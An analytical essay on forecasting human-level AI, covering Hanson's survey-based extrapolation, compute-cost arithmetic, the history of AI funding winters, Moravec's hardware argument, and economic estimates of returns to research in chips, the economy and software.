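2. The price of a given amount of computing has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years that makes 48 tenfold falls, so each dollar buys 10^48 times as much.
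3. Multiplying the two gives 10^53 times as much compute for a single training run.
4. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest run at the end of the wait would therefore use 10^76 FLOP.

They left out the rising share of the economy that goes on AI computing, which would have made the number larger still.

Nobody could carry out such a computation. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and ordinary computers erase bits constantly. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, about 10^34 joules, would be enough for roughly 10^55 erasures at room temperature. The critics knew that the price trend can't run that far, and wanted to show what the forecast implies about how hard the problem is. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less computation than 10^76 FLOP, however one counts it, so human-level AI can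 hardly need that much.

The same arithmetic gives less absurd results for the 2016 survey.

| Forecast from 2020 | Growth in budget | Growth in compute per dollar | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 years | 10^5 | 10^48 | 10^76 FLOP |
| 142 years | about 130 | 10^18 | 10^43 FLOP |
| 36 years | about 3.5 | about 47,000 | 10^28 FLOP |

The critics regard 10^43 FLOP as arguable but still extremely high, because it is on the scale of evolution's computation and human designers should be able to do better than blind trial and error.

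The 36-year forecast has a different problem. At the table's growth rates, the largest run would reach 10^28 FLOP in the 2050s, but spending has grown much faster. The largest known run, for Grok 4, already used about 5 × 10^26, and two more years of fivefold annual growth would be enough to reach 10^28. This doesn't mean that human-level AI is two years away. Most of the 2016 respondents had seen the faster growth after 2010, so their pace reflects more computing than the table does. They were extrapolating from a spending surge, and the critics doubted it could last three decades.

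### Why five per cent may be closer than it sounds

If 10^76 FLOP is absurd, the percentages or Hanson's extrapolation from them must be wrong. The critics suspect people judge progress on the wrong scale.

A saver who starts with $1 and earns 10% a year needs about 241 years to reach $10 billion. The balance passes $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, after 217 years, and the other nine-tenths arrive in the last 24. A forecaster who multiplied 217 by ten would predict more than 2,000 years in total. A *logarithmic scale* avoids this mistake because it counts each multiplication by ten as an equal step. On that scale, the goal is ten steps from $1. The first step, to $10, takes about 24 years, so the forecast for all ten is about 240 years.

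Hanson's respondents may have judged progress in their subfields the way most people judge a bank balance, by its current size. With compound interest, a saver can take 210 years to reach 5% of a goal and only 31 more to reach the rest.

Switching to a logarithmic scale isn't enough to avoid the figure of 10^76, though. That figure already treats every thousandfold increase in computing as worth the same 5%, so anyone who takes the percentages at face value will still arrive at it. The critics therefore add that perceived progress is *end-loaded*, meaning that the last few tenfold increases in inputs before human level will seem to achieve far more than the earlier ones did.

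Their main evidence comes from animals. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history, and their brains are well over a tenth the size of ours. By either measure, evolution had nearly reached humans. Yet most people would probably say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was much less than 90% of the way to a human.

Hanson reads the comparison differently. In the 2019 interview, he deferred to research on cultural evolution, which holds that a person without access to culture isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. On this view, a few modest improvements in imitation, hand control and speech let humans accumulate what others had learned. That weakens the link between brain size and ability, but it also means that small changes late in human evolution had enormous effects, which is more or less what the critics expect of AI.

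One objection to the calculation is that computing may not be the bottleneck. Perhaps nobody would know how to build a human-level AI even with unlimited computing, and progress depends on new ideas that more computing wouldn't bring sooner. The 10^76 FLOP would then result from the long wait for those ideas and wouldn't show how much computing AI requires. The critics can answer that with computing on that scale, researchers could, in principle, rerun something like evolution and would need few new ideas. This answer is strong against a forecast of 372 years but much weaker against one of 80 or 100, because the computing available by then would still be far less than evolution used.

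Hanson might accept the enormous number. In some of his writing, he measures the distance to human-level AI in economic growth rather than years. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so a wait of three centuries would contain twenty doublings. If *brain emulations*, computer copies of particular human brains, arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. Hanson calculates that these would take ten months if emulations made the economy double every month. He also thinks that better algorithms tend to follow better hardware, so it wouldn't surprise him if many more powers of ten were needed.

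If this is his view, his forecast was already an extrapolation from inputs, and it comes out at centuries only if inputs grow no faster than they used to. One can then correct the forecast for the surge in inputs. The 372 years contain about 54 tenfold increases in compute, or one every seven years. Compute for leading language models has recently grown fivefold per year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 17 months, and 54 of them take about 77 years.

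Accounting for the low level of past investment cuts Hanson's forecast by almost four-fifths, to 77 years. But fivefold growth can't continue for that long, so the true reduction would be smaller, and even 77 years is far longer than most forecasters now expect. Anyone who uses Hanson's survey to predict human-level AI within a decade or two must also assume either that the respondents' percentages were too low or that each tenfold increase now achieves much more than it did between 1992 and 2012.

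### The surveyed subfields since 2012

Events since the survey provide some evidence on both points. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Hanson's oldest answers in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). The table compares Christiano's judgements with the progress an unchanged pace would have produced in ten years.

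| Subfield | Expected in ten years at the old pace | Christiano's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 2.5% | Mitchell's letter puzzles almost completely solved |
| Computer-assisted training | under 0.5% | far more than 5% |
| Natural language processing | 10% | much more than 20% |
| Robotic grasping | under 0.5% | at least 10%, and roughly human level in simulation |
| Early human vision | 2.5% | close to human level or past it |

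The evidence on language is the strongest. Christiano had trouble naming a language task at which the models of the time did worse than people, and researchers had begun to use language mainly to pose other, harder problems. Even Cardie's 20%, the highest figure anyone gave for a subfield still short of human level, led to a forecast that was much too slow.

Christiano tested analogy by giving OpenAI's current model ten of the puzzles Mitchell had studied, in which one string of letters changes into another and the solver makes the corresponding change to a third. The model got one wrong. Asked what *z* becomes if *a* becomes *ab*, it answered *zb*, where Christiano thought the puzzle called for *zy*. Ten puzzles of one type are a narrow test of analogical reasoning, but they come from the research programme whose progress Mitchell was estimating, and Hanson had wanted people to judge each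 subfield by its original aims.

The other rows are less certain. Christiano called grasping hard to measure, and succeeding in simulation is much easier than succeeding with real objects. He skipped knowledge representation because he wasn't sure what the term covered. He also wondered whether the answer on early vision belonged in the list. That doubt was probably justified, since Hanson describes Meese as studying human vision, and progress in understanding the brain is different from progress in AI.

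Christiano concluded that the method was making "terrible predictions all over the place". He was not a neutral judge either, since he had called the method uninformative five years earlier, when he put the chance that existing machine learning would scale up to human-level AI above 20%. But the gaps are so wide, especially for language, that a less critical judge would probably have reached the same verdict on the forecasts.

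In the same discussion, Zack M. Davis recalled a more specific prediction by Hanson, that AI would use CYC, a large database of hand-entered facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing first. The mistake matters because Hanson's expectation of slow progress rests largely on his belief that intelligence consists of many specialised tools, each of which must be built separately. That belief is hard to reconcile with a single method that improves translation, question answering and letter puzzles together.

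By 2026 there was also evidence from areas that Hanson's respondents never discussed. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, describes fear and excitement among mathematicians after AI proved a series of outstanding conjectures, including the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, one of the most famous in mathematics. 80,000 Hours quotes a description of programmers writing less and less of the code themselves. Neither case measures what fraction of the way AI has come, but progress of about 5% every twenty years would not have led anyone to expect such results by now.

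The record therefore counts against the assumption of an unchanged pace, though it doesn't show why the pace changed. The computing used for leading systems grew by several powers of ten in the decade after 2012, so a forecaster extrapolating from inputs would have predicted progress far above the old rate. A more general method could also explain the faster progress, as could veterans having underrated their own subfields. Correcting for inputs alone suggests that more than one of these explanations applies. Growing fourfold a year for ten years gives about a millionfold increase, roughly what Hanson's respondents would have associated with forty years at the old rate. By their percentages, that should have brought analogical reasoning another 10% of the way and language another 40%. Christiano's description of both sounds like considerably more progress than that.

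### Hanson's later views

Hanson's own predicted date has moved slightly closer. In the early 2020s, when people were marveling at GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, his median estimate was roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

By then he was relying on a different measure, the share of the world's income that goes to AI rather than to human workers, other machines and ordinary computers. That share had long been very low and had risen very slowly. Measuring it doesn't require guessing what fraction of the way the field has come. But it has the same weakness as the survey when used to extrapolate dates, because it too can look flat for decades before it climbs. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that very long timelines now require the growth of AI revenue to slow dramatically, and that the burden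 of proof is on those who expect this.

In 2019 Hanson also described what would change his mind. He wanted to see single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, such as a new design that made it ten or a hundred times better than its rivals, not just 10% better. He also suggested tracking how automated each occupation in the United States had become. In the data he had studied, the features that predict which jobs become automated had hardly changed in twenty years.

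More recently, in *This time is always different*, Hanson describes AI systems as humanity's descendants, which we should expect to differ from us and to win conflicts with us. He opposes a pause in their development. The post doesn't give a date for human-level AI, but one reader commented that this was the second recent post in which Hanson seemed to have given up his old view that it was decades if not centuries away, and asked him to explain. Hanson still groups AI with the other big changes of the last few centuries, and points out that most of those were also unprecedented in some respect.

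## Whether low funding caused slow progress

The argument from low past investment assumes, without stating it, that early AI research was slow because it was poorly funded. But slow progress could have caused some of the low funding. If human-level AI is very hard to build, early work would disappoint, and funders would take their money elsewhere. In that case, a forecaster who discounted the slow decades as underfunded would be discarding evidence about how hard the problem is.

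The order of events helps distinguish these explanations. If lack of money caused the slow progress, researchers should have run short of it before they got stuck, whereas if difficulty came first, they should have got stuck while money was still plentiful.

### The cuts of the 1970s

Two of the field's founders predicted rapid progress. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces many early forecasts to their original sources and concludes that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much there was.

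Two of the most quoted predictions are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

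The US and British governments both cut funding for AI in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none soon would, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's science research council, and the government ended support for AI at all but two universities. The Defense Department then set up its own review, after which DARPA moved money out of robotics.

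It is unclear how much money American researchers lost overall. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's funding for the three main university centres hardly fell, although the agency began to demand interim reports and more tangible results. The AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States. Nils Nilsson, another researcher, described roughly 1975 to 1985 as a boom in his history of the field, and that period includes most of the winter that Douglas and Verstyuk date to 1974–1980.

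Researchers disagreed about what had gone wrong. When DARPA ended its speech programme after five years, J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of the agency's computing office, said the project had met its main objectives but lacked a conspicuously good demonstration. Others blamed the difficulty of AI. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth meeting, said in 2006 that AI had turned out harder than its founders thought.

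The order of events mostly suggests that AI progressed slowly because the problems were hard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI in 1965, while funding was still generous, and Muehlhauser considers it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that he would probably have been sceptical too if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time. The Mansfield Amendment is an exception, since it came from public concern about military influence on science and had little to do with AI's results.

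Even when a funding cut followed poor results, though, it could do lasting damage. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks (programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells) have severe limits. The proofs were sound, but they were only about simple networks. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing. Funders had given up on the whole approach, which today's leading AI systems use.

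### The collapse after expert systems

Expert systems came with narrower promises. One of the first commercial successes, a program that configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about useful products like this. A search for individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, all of which extrapolated computer power.

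DARPA's Strategic Computing Program aimed to produce an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing naval air battles, but contractors struggled to meet its milestones. Companies that bought expert systems often found them "brittle", in McCarthy's word, because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make a program useless. The firms that sold specialised computers for AI also collapsed, but mainly because ordinary workstations had become cheap. DARPA then cut funding for basic AI research in the 1990s.

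Leading AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could end in disaster. That year, Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical, and that real advances would need breakthroughs in programming.

Low funding is a poor explanation for this failure. US federal spending on AI research rose 2.6-fold between 1984 and 1988, and the industry grew from a few million dollars to billions over the decade, yet the programs still fell short. One could reasonably object that the money went to the wrong work. By 1988 applied projects received 69% of the federal total, and about 60% of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, so the boom did more to sell an existing method than to find a better one. But this objection implies that more money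 would not have helped much unless someone had spent it differently.

### Thirty years at one million instructions per second

Budgets may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that what AI lacked was computing power. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). His explanation is that researchers kept buying cheaper machines.

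| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Approximate cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | as much as a 1998 supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
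| 1994 | – | – | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | – | – | 500 MIPS |

Low funding was only part of the reason for slow progress. Funding fell sharply after the Vietnam War, and laboratories made do with ageing equipment. It recovered in the early 1980s, but more research groups were sharing it. In a graph caption in *ROBOT* (1998), Moravec cites decreasing funding as the reason for the shift to cheaper machines. That explanation fits the 1970s much better than the 1980s.

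Moravec estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS to match the human brain. He thought a computer could do the retina's work with 1,000 MIPS, and he multiplied that by 100,000 because the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. By this estimate, AI researchers had spent thirty years trying to produce intelligence on computers with less processing power than an insect's brain.

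Progress after 1990 fits Moravec's account. Programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove long distances. In 1996 a program proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years. Chess is his best example from before 1990, because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily for forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 using special chips that Moravec rated as equivalent to 3 million MIPS.

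Moravec's figures also give a rough estimate of how much time AI lost. He put the supercomputers of 1990 at a billion calculations per second, or 1,000 MIPS. (The hundred-thousandfold growth must therefore refer mainly to computing power per dollar.) If AI researchers had always used the largest computers, as they did in the 1950s, they would have had 1,000 MIPS in 1990. At the pace of the 1990s, they reached that level on ordinary machines in about 1999. By 1990, cheap computers had put the field about nine years behind where it could have been, a serious delay but much less than thirty years.

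### Were researchers short of hardware or ideas?

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. If it depends on the typical computer, the field could speed up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would produce human-level AI in 20 years, while the price of computing halved every year. Dismissing all but ten researchers would free enough money to give each of them about a hundred times as much computing, so they would have the necessary hardware in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that if adding researchers never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop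 all research, wait for cheap hardware and then hire millions of people.

The model weakens the case that low funding caused slow progress. A hundredfold increase in spending on computers brings AI forward by only six years, because computer prices fall so quickly. If prices fall tenfold every 7.7 years, as the critics of Hanson's long forecast assumed, the same increase brings AI forward by about fifteen years.

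Moravec said that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer, and that even pooling the few million dollars spent on it over decades would not have bought one. This is hard to reconcile with the $274 million that the US government spent on AI research in 1988 alone. His other reason for the lack of faster machines, that McCarthy and many of his students did not think more power was necessary, is more convincing. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy believed existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for a few theoretical breakthroughs. If so, researchers went without faster machines partly by choice.

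In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo space programme could connect a million cheap processors within ten years, for a few billion dollars, and reach what he then took to be the brain's power. Nobody funded it, and his later experience suggests that it would have been harder than he expected. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the power of his desktop workstation.

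Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Chess, speech and image analysis improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they thought computing power limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they believed programs lacked knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with those. Moravec replied that AI's founders had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. Most human intelligence, he argued, is unconscious and requires enormous computing power as well as knowledge.

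Speech recognition supports Moravec, because the main idea existed long before the hardware. James and Janet Baker developed a statistical method at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s and took it to IBM, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. According to the National Research Council, the Bakers' own company released a version for ordinary computers in 1997, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

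Hanson later came closer to Moravec's view. He noticed that algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware in many areas, although very different people develop the two. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas that nobody can test until computers are fast enough. Researchers may also know of better algorithms that only work well on large machines. If he is right, a shortage of computing power leads to a shortage of good algorithms, which will improve more slowly when hardware does.

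Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks that missing knowledge makes any such forecast unreliable. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, stages an imaginary debate with Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. The computers came in 2008, but the AI did not. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things:

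- how much computing power is available
- how much researchers know about intelligence and algorithms
- how much computing power it takes to build human-level AI with a given amount of knowledge

Only the growth of computing power follows a smooth curve. The amount of computing AI requires falls as knowledge grows, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about how fast it falls. Moravec's estimate of that amount rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998.

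This is a strong objection to exact dates, but it doesn't show that hardware was unimportant. Cotra's more recent forecast also started from the brain's computing power. Astral Codex Ten credits it with correctly predicting how much AI would gain from larger scale, but considers its date in the 2050s too late to still be plausible. The earlier hardware-based date was too early. We would expect errors in both directions if computing power matters a great deal but the amount required is unknown.

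### Algorithms that need large computers

Recent experiments have tested whether better algorithms depend on more computing. Researchers measure an algorithm's *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. An earlier study estimated a gain of 22,000 for language models between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this estimate by removing innovations one at a time from small models. The innovations they tested gave a total gain of 7.9, and including other researchers' estimates for those they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100.

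They found the explanation by training models of different sizes. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the switch gave a gain of about 352. A better division of compute between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, gave another 3.7. All the other innovations together gave 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,400. (A sixfold gap from the earlier estimate remains.)

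Algorithms can therefore seem to improve when nobody has had a new idea. The efficiency of a modern transformer design, measured against LSTMs, rises 63% a year only because developers train it with 4.1 times more compute each year. This is a 2.2-fold gain for every tenfold increase in compute. The design's efficiency doesn't rise when it is measured against an ordinary transformer.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a leading model of 2023. A small error in the measured trend would therefore change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

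Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several innovations on small language models. Those they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute. Those they expected to need scale made the smallest models worse, and matched the older methods only as the models grew. A laboratory with little compute could have tried such an idea, seen it fail and dropped it. Some ideas may have failed this way during the slow decades, and those failures would be weak evidence that the ideas were bad.

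Erdil argues that most important software innovations took a lot of experimental compute to discover and seem to work only at large scale. He therefore sees no reason to expect software to keep improving at its present rate if compute stops growing. He doesn't think the case is conclusive, and gives about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats better algorithms as a simple multiplier on compute and so leaves out their dependence on scale, a limitation its developers acknowledge.

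Barnett (2025) offers evidence on the other side in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which lists 36 innovations used in two leading models and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Half could still have been developed if nobody could use more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. But this counts every innovation equally, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, one or two of them produced most of the gain. An innovation can also take little compute to develop but need a huge amount to be worth much.

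These results support the view that a shortage of computing power slowed early AI, but they don't show that a shortage of money did. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that training the smaller of the original 2017 transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. A 1990 supercomputer performing a billion operations per second would have needed about a century to do this. Generous funders could have bought several such machines, but no realistic budget would have made computing as cheap in 1990 as it was in 2017. Forecasters can reasonably give the slow decades less weight because researchers had so little compute, as long as they don't assume that larger grants would have fixed the shortage.

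### When investment follows success

Investment in AI has often followed results. The commercial success of a few expert systems attracted investors in the 1980s, and current spending depends on products that people pay for. Funders have sometimes had other motives. Moravec attributes US support in the 1960s to fear of another Soviet surprise after Sputnik, and American companies formed a research consortium in the 1980s in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. But to the extent that investors react to progress, growing investment is itself a sign of progress, so a forecaster who counts both may be counting the same fact twice.

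Suppose recent AI results are four times as likely if human-level AI is near as they are if it is far away. A forecaster who sees them should multiply the odds that it is near by four. If the forecaster also counts the investment boom as separate evidence, with a factor of three, the total factor becomes twelve. But if investors were only reacting to the same results, the boom adds no new evidence, and the correct factor is still four. Investment adds information only if investors know something that isn't in the public results.

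The overlap can be hard to see because the same growth appears in several statistics. Erdil calculated in 2025 that the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year per H100 chip or equivalent, and that this figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Revenue had grown because companies were running more chips, so the two had risen at about the same rate.

Investment pays for future experiments, so it still affects progress, whatever prompted it. A forecaster can use it to project how fast AI will improve, but shouldn't also count it as independent evidence that human-level AI is close. Sceptics can make the same mistake with the AI winters. If funders left because results were poor, the poor results and the cuts are not two separate reasons to think human-level AI is far away.

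## How much progress extra investment buys

Extra money might speed up AI research proportionally, only slightly, or only for a while. All three outcomes are consistent with the fourth premise, that more input brings faster progress, but they lead to very different forecasts. Economists distinguish them with a standard equation, which they have fitted to data on computer chips, the US economy and several kinds of software.

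### The research production equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

The left side is the speed at which technology improves. The symbols on the right are:

- A, the current level of technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the equation to AI and take A to be the efficiency of algorithms. It doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same ability.
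- L, the number of researchers.
- δ (delta), a constant that depends on the units.
- λ (lambda), which measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is below 1, people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes as stepping on toes.
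- φ (phi), the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is positive if old discoveries serve as tools for making new ones, and negative if the main effect is that the easy discoveries are gone.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a funder suddenly pays for ten times as many researchers. L^λ rises by a factor of 10^0.5, so progress immediately becomes about 3.2 times as fast.

What happens next depends on φ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so each improvement makes the next improvement of the same percentage harder. The growth rate stays constant only when growth in L exactly makes up for this, which happens at

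growth rate of A = λn ÷ (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of L. The funder's tenfold jump raised L but left n alone, so the growth rate of A drifts back to where it started.

In the table, λ and φ are both 0.5, and the number of researchers grows 10% a year before the change. (All rates compound continuously.) In the middle column, the funder multiplies the number of researchers by ten once, and growth then continues at 10% a year. In the last column, the number of researchers doesn't jump but grows 30% a year after the change.

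| Years after the change | Growth of A after a one-off tenfold jump | Growth of A after a lasting rise in n to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 21% | 15% |
| 10 | 17% | 21% |
| 20 | 13% | 27% |
| Long run | 10% | 30% |

The one-off tenfold jump in the number of researchers eventually leaves technology permanently 23 years ahead of its old path, because that is how long the number would have taken to grow tenfold on its own. As long as λ is positive and φ is below 1, their values affect only how quickly the field gains this lead. In this example, the field gains 12 of the 23 years in the first decade.

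Similarly, a forecaster who has measured the old pace of progress can work out the new long-run pace in the last column without knowing λ or φ, because both appear in the old pace too and cancel. If inputs grow three times as fast, technology eventually does too. But five years after funding began to grow faster, progress would be only 50% faster than before, and someone who checked then might wrongly conclude that money buys little progress.

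All of this requires φ to be below 1. If φ were exactly 1, the growth rate would depend on the number of researchers itself, and a one-off jump in that number would raise the growth rate permanently. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also find it below 1. This is why Davidson counts research effort in percentage increases.

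### Computer chips and the US economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of diminishing returns. It compares the growth of research effort with the growth of what that effort produced, in a range of industries, products and firms. Its main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for semiconductors has fallen by 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

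After 1971, chips improved at a steady exponential rate even though the industry hired many more researchers, because the extra researchers only made up for the growing difficulty. A forecaster who knew in 1971 that this hiring was coming might have wrongly predicted that progress would accelerate. Under the equation, we should expect steady exponential progress when effort grows at a constant rate, however large the total increase.

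Returns to research can diminish and still be very high. Economists summarise them with the ratio r = λ ÷ (1 − φ), the percentage by which technology grows in the long run for each 1% growth in research effort. Chip density doubled every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year, and research effort grew about 6.8% a year to sustain it, so r was about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly enough that each 1% of extra effort still came with about 5% more density.

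The economy as a whole is a much less favourable case. It also provides the largest example outside computing of a long expansion in research with good yearly figures. Between 1948 and 2014, US research effort grew 5.15% a year, or nearly thirtyfold. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold. Bloom and colleagues estimate r at about 0.32, assuming λ is 1.

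Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the equation to the same data and got 0.25, close to the original figure. They also tested whether the data show that research effort has any effect at all. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.13), in which case progress depends on time and past progress but not on effort.

Erdil and colleagues' result doesn't establish that λ = 0, which would mean that calendar extrapolation is right and the argument from low past investment is wrong. Research effort and productivity both grew smoothly for 66 years, with a correlation of 0.974, and two smooth upward curves contain very little information about whether one causes the other. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating λ from φ, the 66 yearly observations provide about as much information as three independent ones. Effort is also hard to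 measure. Bloom and colleagues divided national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, but graduates in 1949 were quite different from graduates in 2015.

AI's history has a similar problem, since its inputs and results also rose together for long stretches. Finding out what effort contributes requires a field where someone carefully recorded the results as effort rose and fell.

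### Returns to software research

Erdil and colleagues studied how progress relates to effort in Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since the early 2010s. The volunteers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of these tests completed per day. To measure progress, they converted 255 measurements of the program's strength into how much less computing it needed to play equally well.

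Erdil and colleagues found that effort did matter here, rejecting the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.004). Their best estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.83 for r. At that λ, doubling effort makes progress 31% faster at first, and a tenfold increase makes it about 2.5 times as fast. Most of a sudden increase in effort is therefore lost to duplication, at least in the short run.

The estimate's weak point, as they acknowledge, is that volunteers may run more tests when the program seems ready to improve. This is a small-scale version of the problem that investment follows success, and it could bias the estimate in either direction. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing effort, but they found nothing suitable.

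The chess program's efficiency grew 55% a year, while the number of tests grew 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, three times the careful estimate. This shortcut works only when both have been growing steadily for a long time.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They combined that rate with loose starting assumptions, under which r could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 37, and measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The table lists their results beside the figures for chips and the economy. The last column shows how much research each doubling of technology takes compared with the previous one, when growth is steady.

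| Field | Period | r | Research per doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) | 16 times |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.6 times |
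| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.5 times |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 1.2 times |
| Chip density | early 1970s to 2010s | about 5 | 1.1 times |

The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the probability if the number of authors is the right measure of effort, but Erdil and colleagues warn that it may not be. For computer vision, they counted only authors whose work also involved deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which was a tiny field in 2012. Their figures imply that this group nearly doubled every year. If progress in vision drew on the work of everyone publishing on AI, whose papers grew in number by about 26% a year, the same improvement would give an r of about 4. A new field almost always appears to grow fast when it is defined narrowly, so narrow definitions produce low estimates of r.

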